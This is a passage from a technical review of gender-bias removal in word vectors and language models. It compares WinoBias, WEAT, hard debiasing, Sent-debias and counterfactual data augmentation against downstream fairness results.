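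Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, identify conditions under which complete erasure is possible. They use a conditional autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses a vector into a code and another rebuilds the vector from the code and a separate label, such as male or female. The code doesn't need to contain gender because the label supplies it. They prove that, under their other assumptions, no classifier can recover the concept if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the label. This independence must hold for the whole population that the data come from, so researchers with a finite list of words can look for violations but can't confirm that there are none.

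## Whether removal reduces bias in downstream tasks

Removing gender from word vectors matters mainly if it changes what software does with them. Bolukbasi and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, justified their work by the harm that biased vectors could do in search engines and hiring tools. Both justifications assume that making the vectors less biased makes the systems that use them less biased. The evidence for this is mixed. Removing the gender direction cut the gender gap by half or more in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but it made a program that sorts biographies by occupation less fair.

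### What could break the link

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, point out that research on debiasing vectors depends on this claim, and write that they knew of no earlier study that confirmed it. It could fail in several ways:

- A system also learns from its own training examples. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, examined OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text. Of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns, over 80% are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title.
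- Many systems adjust the word vectors while they learn a task, which can put gender back. Researchers can prevent this by freezing the vectors.
- A system can use residual bias, since a classifier can often recover a word's gender leaning after the gender direction is gone.
- The text itself contains names and pronouns, and the system may use a second set of vectors that nobody has debiased.

### How WinoBias works

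Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Zhao and colleagues created the WinoBias test to find out whether stereotypes affect coreference resolution. One sentence in the test is "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous."

In one WinoBias sentence, a CEO raises a receptionist's salary because "he" is generous. "He" must refer to the CEO, because the person who raises someone's salary is the generous one. Most CEOs are men, so the sentence fits the stereotype. WinoBias also contains the same sentence with "she", which still refers to the CEO even though the stereotype points to the receptionist. A system that matches pronouns to stereotypes will get the first version right and the second wrong.

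The test has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, half for development and half for final testing. US employment figures determine which occupations count as male and which as female. Some of the resulting stereotypes are weak. Women make up 52% of editors and 48% of salespeople, so "editor" counts as female and "salesperson" as male.

The CEO sentence belongs to Type 1, which requires knowledge of the world. In Type 2 sentences, grammar helps show whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." If "him" meant the secretary, the sentence would need "himself".

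The bias score is the difference between a system's F1 on stereotyped sentences and its F1 on anti-stereotyped ones. F1 is the F-score described earlier, here applied to the links the system makes, on a scale of 0 to 100. A system passes if, within each of the two sentence types, it does equally well on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Zhao and colleagues warn that the test can show that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased.

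They tested three systems, one based on hand-written rules, one on hand-designed features and one on a neural network, and found an average gap of 21.1 points. Rudinger and colleagues independently built a similar test, Winogender, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They also found bias in three systems, and its size for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

WinoBias is designed to be difficult, and ordinary text usually offers more clues about whom a pronoun refers to. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. So a gap of 20 or 30 points on WinoBias doesn't mean that a system makes far more mistakes about women in everyday use.

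### Coreference with debiased vectors

In the GN-GloVe paper, Zhao and colleagues trained the neural coreference system with different vectors and tested it on Type 1 sentences:

| Vectors | OntoNotes | Stereotyped sentences | Anti-stereotyped sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 66.5 | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard debiasing | 66.2 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 66.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
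| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

This is good evidence for the causal claim, because only the vectors changed and the gap fell by nearly half. General accuracy on OntoNotes barely fell. Deleting GN-GloVe's gender coordinate also narrowed the gap, as expected if that coordinate stores stereotypes.

But about half of the gap remained, even with the best vectors. Part of the narrowing came from doing worse on stereotyped sentences. After hard debiasing, the system gained 8.9 points on anti-stereotyped sentences and lost 5.6 on stereotyped ones. Some loss is unavoidable when a system stops relying on stereotypes, because they had helped it get stereotyped sentences right.

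The remaining gap could come from residual bias in the vectors or from the training text. In the WinoBias paper, Zhao and colleagues changed both the vectors and the text. They replaced names with codes such as "E1", used hard-debiased vectors, and added a copy of the training text with male and female terms swapped. These are the neural system's gaps on the development sentences:

| Changes | Gap, Type 1 | Gap, Type 2 |
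|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped text | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Debiased vectors reduced the Type 1 gap from 21.3 to 7.9, and training on gender-swapped text with ordinary vectors reduced it slightly more. Using both nearly closed the gap. Both the vectors and the training text therefore seem to contribute to the bias, and correcting only one leaves some of it. On the final test sentences, the system with all three changes had gaps of 2.1 and 0.4.

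Debiased vectors removed 63% of the gap here, compared with 48% in the GN-GloVe paper. Replacing the names may have helped by removing another gender cue.

### Sentences with no gendered words

WinoBias sentences always contain "he" or "she", and hard debiasing makes neutral words equally similar to both, so the test can't show how residual bias between neutral words affects a system. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) uses sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Here "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype because people associate both nursing and beauty with women. If the two occupations are swapped, "they" refers to the doctor, but the stereotype still favors the nurse.

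Dawkins used a newer coreference system that combines GloVe vectors with contextual vectors from the language model ELMo, and debiased only the GloVe vectors. Dawkins compared several methods, including INLP, which removes one direction after another, and Kumar and colleagues' RAN, which pushes apart neutral words that are close because of gender.

| Vectors | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap with swapped training text |
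|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Hard debiasing closed three-quarters of the WinoBias gap but less than a fifth of the SoWinoBias gap. GN-GloVe nearly eliminated the WinoBias gap but slightly widened the SoWinoBias gap. These results would be expected if the system relies on residual bias, because removing the link between "nurse" and "she" leaves the link between "nurse" and "beautiful" in place.

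The INLP result doesn't fit this explanation well. Before Dawkins added swapped text, INLP had the largest gap on SoWinoBias, so hiding gender from linear classifiers evidently isn't enough to stop a coreference system from using stereotypes.

All the adjectives in SoWinoBias are stereotypically female, so the correct answer in a stereotyped sentence is always a female-dominated occupation. A system that tends to link "they" to such occupations, whatever the adjective, would show the same gap. Adding stereotypically male adjectives would distinguish between the two explanations.

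The results in the last column are erratic. Swapped text reduced the gap to 2.4 points with GN-GloVe but raised it to 27.0 with hard debiasing, for no obvious reason in the methods themselves. Dawkins gives one score per combination, so only repeated training runs would show how much of this is chance.

The effect of removal also depends on the coreference system. RAN reduced the WinoBias gap to 0.4 in the older system, the best result of any method that Dawkins lists, but the gap was still 19.6 in the newer system.

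### Textual inference

Another test uses textual inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) paired sentences such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". The occupation doesn't reveal the person's gender, so the correct answer is always neutral. They combined 164 occupations with 27 verbs, 184 objects and three gendered pairs (man–woman, guy–girl and gentleman–lady) to make over two million sentence pairs.

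A program using GloVe vectors often gave a different answer. For example, it gave a 50% probability that "The driver owns a cabinet" implies "The man owns a cabinet", and a 65% probability that it contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet".

Dev and colleagues then removed the he − she direction from every word, including the gendered ones, and trained the program again. As a control, they removed random directions instead:

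| Vectors | Pairs judged neutral | Pairs judged neutral with over 70% probability |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| GloVe without he − she | 51.9% | 29.7% |
| GloVe without a random direction (average of eight) | 40.5% | 11.8% |

The result is convincing because removing an arbitrary direction, as a control, changed almost nothing. The program still gave a wrong answer for 48% of the pairs, but some of those errors may not be gender bias. If it answered that "The accountant ate a bagel" implies both "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel", it would be wrong twice without treating the genders differently. A score that compared the answers for "man" and "woman" would separate bias from general inaccuracy.

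The experiment also provides little evidence about hard debiasing, which keeps gender in words such as "man" and "woman". Dev and colleagues instead projected every word, partly to avoid the residual bias that Gonen and Goldberg had found.

### Classifying biographies

Keeping gender in the gendered words may be a mistake in some tasks. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested hard debiasing on a program that predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. The study used 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations and kept the word vectors frozen.

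They measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates between men and women. If the program correctly identifies 90% of male surgeons but only 80% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. They averaged the gaps across all occupations, ignoring which gender did better. They also trained a second classifier to guess each person's gender from the program's internal representation of the biography.

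| Vectors or text | Accuracy | True positive gap | Accuracy at guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by 31%. Strong debiasing, which removes the gender direction from every word and makes the members of each listed pair identical, reduced the gap by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy.

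Prost and colleagues think that hard debiasing makes the signal from words such as "she" easier to pick out. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components add noise. Suppose a woman's biography has 100 words, five of them gendered, each with a component of 0.4 towards the female end. These five contribute 0.02 to the biography's average. If the neutral words average between −0.05 and 0.05, they shift that average by up to 0.0475 in either direction, which can hide the 0.02. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender components to zero, so only the 0.02 remains.

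The real biographies partly support this explanation. The average gender components of men's and women's biographies overlapped heavily when computed from all the words, but separated clearly when computed from only the gendered words. However, the accuracy of guessing gender rose only from 86% to 88% after hard debiasing, and a larger rise would have supported the explanation more strongly. A neural network can also detect a single "she" without averaging it with the other words.

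Prost and colleagues also tried each half of strong debiasing alone. Removing the gender direction from every word raised the gap to 0.103. Making the words in each listed pair identical, without removing the direction from other words, lowered it to 0.080, half the improvement from the full method. The program could still tell words such as "he" and "she" apart when only the gender direction was removed, because they differ in more than one direction.

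### One model and two fairness measures

Changing the fairness measure can reverse a conclusion about the same model. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested debiasing methods on the language models BERT and ALBERT. The tasks were classifying biographies from 14 occupations and detecting toxic online comments. Each experiment was repeated ten times with different splits of the data.

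Besides the true positive gap, they used a counterfactual score. A program swaps the gendered words and names in each test text, and the score is the average change in the model's predicted probability. A model whose predictions never changed would score zero.

Of the methods they tested, Sent-debias is the closest to hard debiasing. It finds gender directions by comparing sentences with gender-swapped copies, then removes those directions from the vector for a whole sentence. Context-debias retrains the model so that stereotyped words are at right angles to gendered ones. These are the results for BERT:

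| Treatment | Biographies, true positive gap | Biographies, counterfactual score | Comments, true positive gap | Comments, counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.116 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| Swapped copies added to the task data | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

On biographies, Sent-debias reduced the counterfactual score by 86% but left the true positive gap almost unchanged. On comments, it improved the counterfactual score, but the true positive gap grew. A researcher who reported only one measure could have called the method a success or a failure, depending on which measure they chose.

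The counterfactual score compares a model's predictions for a text and its gender-swapped copy. Sent-debias is designed to remove exactly that difference, so a large improvement in this score is expected. The true positive gap compares real women with real men, whose biographies may differ in much more than pronouns and names. If women in some occupation tend to describe their work differently from men, a model can identify their occupation correctly less often, even with all gendered words removed.

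Tokpo and colleagues conclude that no method applied only to the language model consistently made the tasks fairer, and they recommend combining such methods with changes to the task data. For the biographies, even the evidence for changing the data is modest on one measure, because the true positive gap fell only from 0.135 to 0.122, which is less than the reported error margins of 0.02 to 0.03.

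### WEAT scores and bias in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether a change in a WEAT score predicts a change in a system's behaviour. The answer matters because WEAT is widely used. They counted 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that used it or its version for sentences.

They trained word2vec and fastText vectors (fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling). Then they made the vectors less biased and, to get a wider range of scores, more biased. They did this either by deleting some of the stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by using Attract-Repel, which moves chosen words in the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They froze each set of vectors, trained a system with it and compared the vectors' WEAT score with the system's bias. The tasks were coreference in English and hate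 speech detection in English and Spanish.

Across hundreds of trained systems, they found no correlation that held in all conditions:

- In English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec and no significant correlation for fastText.
- In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship. For recall, the share of hateful tweets that a system catches, the correlation was positive when they had moved finished vectors and negative when they had changed the training text.
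- In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants had a reliable positive correlation with WEAT.

The vectors also affected hate speech detection in ways that are hard to predict. Before any changes, precision was 10 points higher on hate speech against men than against women in systems with fastText vectors, but 4 points lower in systems with word2vec vectors.

These results are a strong argument against using WEAT to decide whether a system is safe to release. They are weaker evidence about the methods that use pair lists, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately left out hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. They expected both methods to change WEAT scores without changing bias downstream, because words mostly keep their old neighbours after debiasing. The coreference results contradict this expectation, since both methods substantially reduced the WinoBias gap.

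### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In WinoBias, a system has to connect a pronoun with an occupation, which is the link that hard debiasing targets. Prost and colleagues instead trained a classifier on roughly 278,000 labelled biographies, in which gender and occupation often went together. The classifier could learn that link from the biographies, regardless of what the vectors contained.

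Prost and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues both froze their word vectors, so retraining of the vectors can't explain their negative results. Retraining might explain some of the results for BERT, which Tokpo and colleagues trained further on each task. Neither study with frozen vectors also trained the same systems with adjustable ones, so the size of retraining's effect is unknown.

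Prost and colleagues' finding that hard debiasing increases bias could be due to chance and needs replication. They report a single figure for each condition, and their main changes in the true positive gap, 0.028 and 0.022, are about as large as the error margins that Tokpo and colleagues found in a similar task. Prost and colleagues' figures may be steadier, though, because they average over 28 occupations instead of 14. The coreference results also come mostly from single runs, but hard debiasing reduced the Type 1 gap by 13 to 22 points in three separate experiments, which chance is unlikely to explain.

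### Whether WEAT measured the right bias

The lack of a correlation doesn't necessarily refute the causal claim, because the measure may be at fault. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, noticed that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared different kinds of gender bias. One of their WEAT tests measures whether mathematics is closer to men and the arts to women. WinoBias measures whether a system associates physicians with men and secretaries with women, so vectors could improve on one test without improving on the other.

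Katô and Miyao repeated the analysis with matching words. For WinoBias, they calculated WEAT from the test's own occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they selected words that were typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both kinds of vectors and several ways of scoring the systems:

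| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with WinoBias gap | Correlation with gender gap in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, the correlation went from almost none to very strong when the researchers matched the words. This is good evidence for the causal claim in that task, because the researchers changed the vectors themselves and the systems' behaviour changed with them.

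The correlation probably overstates how well WEAT would work in practice. Katô and Miyao adjusted the vectors with an expanded version of the same word list that they used to measure them, and included vectors they deliberately made more biased. A developer usually has to choose between vectors that differ less, and doesn't know in advance which words will matter.

Matching the words helped little with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this task is too different from WEAT, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A coreference system, by contrast, has to connect particular words, and WEAT measures how close those words are.

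Studies of language models also show how much the match matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and bias in a task. When the measure used WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a version of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in classifying biographies, while another common intrinsic measure correlated more weakly. That comparison included only five models, too few to say which measure is better.

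Better matching therefore makes some intrinsic measures usable, but a measure that works only with the task's own words or data can't be used to certify a set of vectors for every use. A developer who downloads ready-made vectors would want that general certification. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a growing tendency in the literature to treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

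Katô and Miyao advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, even with matched words. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still did about 10 points better on stereotyped sentences.

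## Pair lists in language models and their training text

A language model such as BERT computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, so researchers can't subtract a gender direction from a fixed table of word vectors. Some instead put the paired words into sentences and estimate a direction from the sentence vectors, while others use the pairs to swap gendered words in a model's training text. Both approaches can lower bias scores, but the results vary between models and tests, and ordinary extra training sometimes lowers the scores just as much.

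### One word, many vectors

BERT stores a starting vector for each word or piece of a word, as a word embedding does. Its layers then adjust that vector using the rest of the sentence, so "grandfather" gets different vectors in "my grandfather called" and "they will grandfather the old contracts".

Giving a word a different vector in each sentence separates its noun and verb senses, but makes hard debiasing difficult to apply. The list of exempt words works because a vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list every sentence that should keep its gender, such as "she gave birth to me", or every sentence that should lose it. Equalizing would likewise need a list of every pair of matching sentences. Editing only the stored vectors may achieve little, because later layers can recover gender from the surrounding words.

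GN-GloVe trains new word vectors, but training a new language model takes much more computation. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* that one machine can train GloVe vectors within a few hours, while models like BERT took hundreds of machines several weeks. They therefore looked for a correction that works on a model that has already been trained.

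### Estimating a direction from sentences

Their method, Sent-debias, starts from the same ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used:

1. Find real sentences that contain a word from one of the pairs.
2. Copy each sentence with the word's counterpart in its place, so that "his fans walked out" gains the partner "her fans walked out".
3. Run both versions through the model to get one vector for each sentence.
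4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions v₁ to vₖ that best capture the difference between the versions.
5. Subtract those directions from the vector h of any new sentence: h′ = h − Σ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ.

As with word pairs, the result of the fourth step depends on how the researcher centres the vectors. Suppose the first coordinate records gender and the second records topic. Two male sentences have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their female copies have (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Centring each pair on its midpoint leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first principal component is gender. Centring the male and female sentences each on their own group's average leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first component is topic. The paper's main formula uses the second kind of centring, but the subscripts in its step-by-step algorithm suggest the first, which is the one that makes sense.

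Liang and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, spoken video reviews and the television series *Friends*. They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that puts the test words into simple sentences. Debiasing with the collected sentences reduced BERT's average effect size across six gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256. When they estimated the gender direction from bare templates such as "This is a" followed by the word, the average fell only to 0.298. Debiasing BERT's word vectors and averaging them gave 0.861, far above the original 0.354, although averaging also changes how the sentence vector is made.

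Results improved overall but got worse on one test, which compares career and family words using terms like "he" and "she". The effect on that test went from +0.108 to −0.437, so a weak association became a stronger one in the opposite direction.

More sentences, and sentences from more sources, generally gave lower and steadier scores. When Xiao and Li estimated grammatical gender, however, fixed templates gave them a cleaner direction than Wikipedia did. The two results are compatible because swapping "his" for "her" keeps the rest of a sentence the same, so its topic cancels out, which doesn't happen with masculine and feminine nouns for objects because they appear in different Wikipedia sentences.

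Sent-debias removes the gender direction from every sentence, even those that are properly about a woman or a man. With the direction removed, BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Researchers also have to estimate the direction again whenever they train the model further, because training changes the model's vectors.

### A female plumber in Dutch

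Sentence vectors would need less correction if a model relied on explicit information about gender rather than on stereotypes. *Is She Even Relevant?* tested this with a BERT model trained from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. The researchers collected up to 200 occurrences of each word in 60 gendered pairs and trained a linear classifier to separate the male and female vectors. They used the classifier's weights as the gender direction. By the end of training, the classifier was correct on over 92% of the vectors. The best single coordinate gave 77% accuracy, but removing it hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, so the information was spread across many coordinates.

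The researchers then wrote 5,148 short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and projected the occupation's vector onto the direction to see whether it fell on the female or male side. Context did not fully determine the result. The occupation's side matched the subject's gender far more often when the sentence fitted a stereotype, and occupation words without a female ending tended to fall on the male side even when the subject was a woman.

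This shows that computing a vector in context does not by itself override a stereotype. The model may still have encoded the subject's gender in the vector for "zij" or in another direction. The scoring formula may also contribute to the male default. The classifier separates the genders by the sign of w · x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant, but the published gender score is only w · x. Unless b is close to zero, leaving it out shifts every occupation's score towards the same gender. The model was also small and trained on little text, so a larger one might make better use of the pronoun.

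### Five methods on the same models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Three of the methods used a list of 57 gendered pairs, which they credit to the WinoBias paper by Zhao and colleagues:

- **Counterfactual data augmentation** trains the model further on Wikipedia text with gendered words swapped.
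- **Sent-debias** removes directions estimated from swapped sentences.
- **INLP**, described earlier, here removes the directions that tell sentences with male words, female words or neither apart.

The other two methods, Dropout and Self-Debias, need no word pairs. Dropout trains the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text while randomly switching off more of its internal connections than usual. Self-Debias first prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability in the real output of words that the prompt made more likely.

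Besides SEAT, the comparison used StereoSet, which measures how often a model rates a stereotyped completion as more likely than one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%. Lower perplexity means a model predicts ordinary text better, but the figures for BERT and GPT-2 are not comparable with each other.

| Method | BERT: SEAT | BERT: StereoSet | BERT: perplexity | GPT-2: SEAT | GPT-2: StereoSet | GPT-2: perplexity |
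|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.3% | 4.5 | 0.113 | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| Augmentation | 0.722 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 0.480 | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.7% | 4.2 | 0.476 | 63.4% | 37.4 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 6.2 | 0.119 | 60.2% | 42.5 |
| Sent-debias | 0.434 | 59.4% | 4.5 | 0.251 | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.3% | 5.5 | – | 60.8% | 31.9 |

Sent-debias gave GPT-2 the best StereoSet score in the table but more than doubled its perplexity. Meade and colleagues warn that a model choosing at random would score a perfect 50% on StereoSet, so a debiased model can improve its score just by getting worse at language. INLP lowered BERT's bias scores the most but raised its perplexity by over a third.

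Self-Debias was judged the strongest method overall, although it worsened ALBERT's gender score on StereoSet from 59.9% to 61.5%. It also leaves the model's vectors unchanged, so it can't help a classifier built on them.

Augmentation had little effect on scores in these tests. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with minimally altered versions, it lowered BERT's score from 57.3% to 56.1%. The published percentages fit a test with 262 gender items, so the difference is three items.

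Something besides the swapped words seems to have affected GPT-2's SEAT scores. Augmentation and dropout raised the average to almost the same level and gave similar scores on each of the six tests. Dropout does not swap words, but both methods train the model for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia. This extra training is the most likely cause, although the comparison did not include a model that received only the extra training.

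### Swapping the words in the text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes a model's training text instead of correcting its vectors. In the two-sided version, a program copies each sentence that contains a word on the pair list, swaps that word for its partner, and adds the copy to the text. In the one-sided version, the copy replaces the original sentence.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object in *It's All in the Name* to keeping both the original and the gender-swapped copy of a text, because duplication produces unnatural statistics. For example, almost every word occurs an even number of times. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half and keeps only one version. Swapping whole documents at a time keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences.

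Görge and colleagues also replace sentences, but only to turn words of the more common gender into words of the less common one. In most English text this means changing male words to female ones. The difference matters for stereotypes about women. Suppose, hypothetically, that "he" appears near "engineer" 8 times and "she" twice, while "he" appears near "nurse" once and "she" 9 times. The expected counts after each procedure are:

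| Procedure | "Engineer": he / she | "Nurse": he / she |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 8 / 2 | 1 / 9 |
| Two-sided augmentation | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Substitution in both directions | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Replacing half of the male words only | 4 / 6 | 0.5 / 9.5 |

The last procedure corrects the stereotype about engineers but slightly strengthens the one about nurses, because it never changes a female nurse to a male one.

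Augmentation can look very effective when the measure closely matches the swaps. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* reports that further training on augmented text lowered BERT's bias score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08. The score compares the probabilities the model gives the two pronouns in sentences about professions, and augmentation balances the same two pronouns. The small changes that Meade and colleagues found on StereoSet are a better guide to associations that don't involve a listed word.

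### Where swapping goes wrong

Depending on the grammar of the sentence, "her" can become "his" or "him", and "his" can become "her" or "hers". Software that labels parts of speech solves most such cases, but it can't determine whether "Mr." should become "Mrs." or "Ms.", and the list of 57 pairs contains both.

Swapping only the listed words leaves names unchanged, so "Elizabeth said she was queen" becomes "Elizabeth said he was king". An earlier form of augmentation, by Lu and colleagues, avoided this by not swapping gendered words that referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can reinforce a stereotype. Suppose a text has ten sentences about a named male executive and two about a female executive identified only as "she". The swapped copy keeps "he" in the first ten and changes "she" to "he" in the other two. The original and the copy together then have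 22 sentences about male executives and 2 about female ones, so the ratio has worsened from 5:1 to 11:1.

Replacing every name with a code, as the WinoBias researchers did, also avoids mismatched sentences. But *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real text contains names, so the links between names and gender remain when people use the system.

"In 1789 he became the first president of the United States" becomes false if "he" is changed to "she". To avoid this, Görge and colleagues skip sentences that contain a year or certain political and historical keywords. Such a filter will also skip sentences in which the words could be swapped safely, and it can miss historical claims that contain neither a year nor a keyword.

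Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that swapping these words teaches a model that a manager is a man. Words such as "breastfeed" have no counterpart, so swapping can't balance them.

### Pairing first names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped first names, using the 2,500 most common male and 2,500 most common female names in US Social Security records. Paired names should be similarly specific to one gender and similarly common. If "Taylor" were paired with "John", a man called Taylor would become John, and the swap would not change his gender. If "James" were paired with the rare name "Sybil", then "Sybil" would appear mostly in text written about men and become associated with them.

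Each name was plotted by how often parents gave it to children of its main gender and how often to children of the other. An algorithm then paired the names so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. Separate software checked whether words such as "Rose" and "Mark" were used as names in a given sentence.

Hall Maudslay et al. (2019) trained word2vec vectors on news articles and Wikipedia, so their results concern fixed vectors. They repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test with a purity score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the clusters match gender perfectly. Substitution with names lowered purity by 58% for the news vectors, to 0.42, and by 39% for the Wikipedia vectors, to 0.61. Adding the same names to the pairs that hard debiasing equalizes lowered purity by only 11% for the news vectors and 1% for the Wikipedia vectors, so the longer list doesn't explain the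 improvement.

Substitution also preserved useful gender information better than hard debiasing did. On analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, the news vectors had an error rate of 9.3% without debiasing and 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing. The swapping methods produced lower error rates than no debiasing.

Projection (hard debiasing) reduced measured bias more on some direct tests. In the WEAT test that links names with career and family, the news vectors had an effect size of 1.74 before treatment, 1.45 after substitution with names and 0.59 after hard debiasing with names. Even after substitution with names, a classifier could recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the most gendered words in the Wikipedia vectors. Balancing pronouns and names evidently leaves other differences between the contexts of these words, such as their topics.

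### Better swaps for a modern text collection

Görge and colleagues tested two versions of augmentation on the text collection they had used to build their word list, using the 142 pairs left after checking. The simple version changed half of the eligible sentences at random. The careful version skipped historical and political sentences, had a language model choose most of the replacement words, and had a model check the result. One person reviewed 100 sentences from each version and judged the decision whether to swap correct for 40% with the simple version and 77% with the careful one.

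The representation score for two groups is how far the male share of gendered words is from one half. The original text had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, so the male share was 71.6% and the score was 0.216. The simple version lowered the score to 0.121 and the careful version lowered it to 0.080.

The score does not show which gender is in the majority, but the published counts suggest that the simple version left mostly female words and the careful version mostly male words. The simple version changed 189,667 sentences. Even if it turned only one male word into a female one in each, female words would have become the majority, so its score of 0.121 almost certainly means about 62% female words. The careful version changed only 80,279 sentences and probably left about 58% male words.

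### Why ordinary fine-tuning matters

Görge and colleagues tested whether debiased text produces a less biased model by fine-tuning (further training) three existing models, Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on about 19 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained one copy of each model on the original text and others on the two augmented versions. The augmented versions also lacked 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences, so the experiment tests filtering and swapping together.

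They used five standard benchmarks. HellaSwag measures general performance and the other four measure bias. RedditBias and BBQ should be close to 0, CrowS-Pairs close to 0.5, and HONEST, which detects hurtful completions, as low as possible. These are the results for the largest model:

| Training | RedditBias | HONEST | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 | 60.0% |
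| Original text | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Simple augmentation | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Careful augmentation | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 | 54.6% |

Careful augmentation improved all four bias benchmarks relative to the untouched model, but fine-tuning on the original, biased text improved three of them more. Both lowered the HellaSwag score by similar amounts, so swapping words did not cause the drop.

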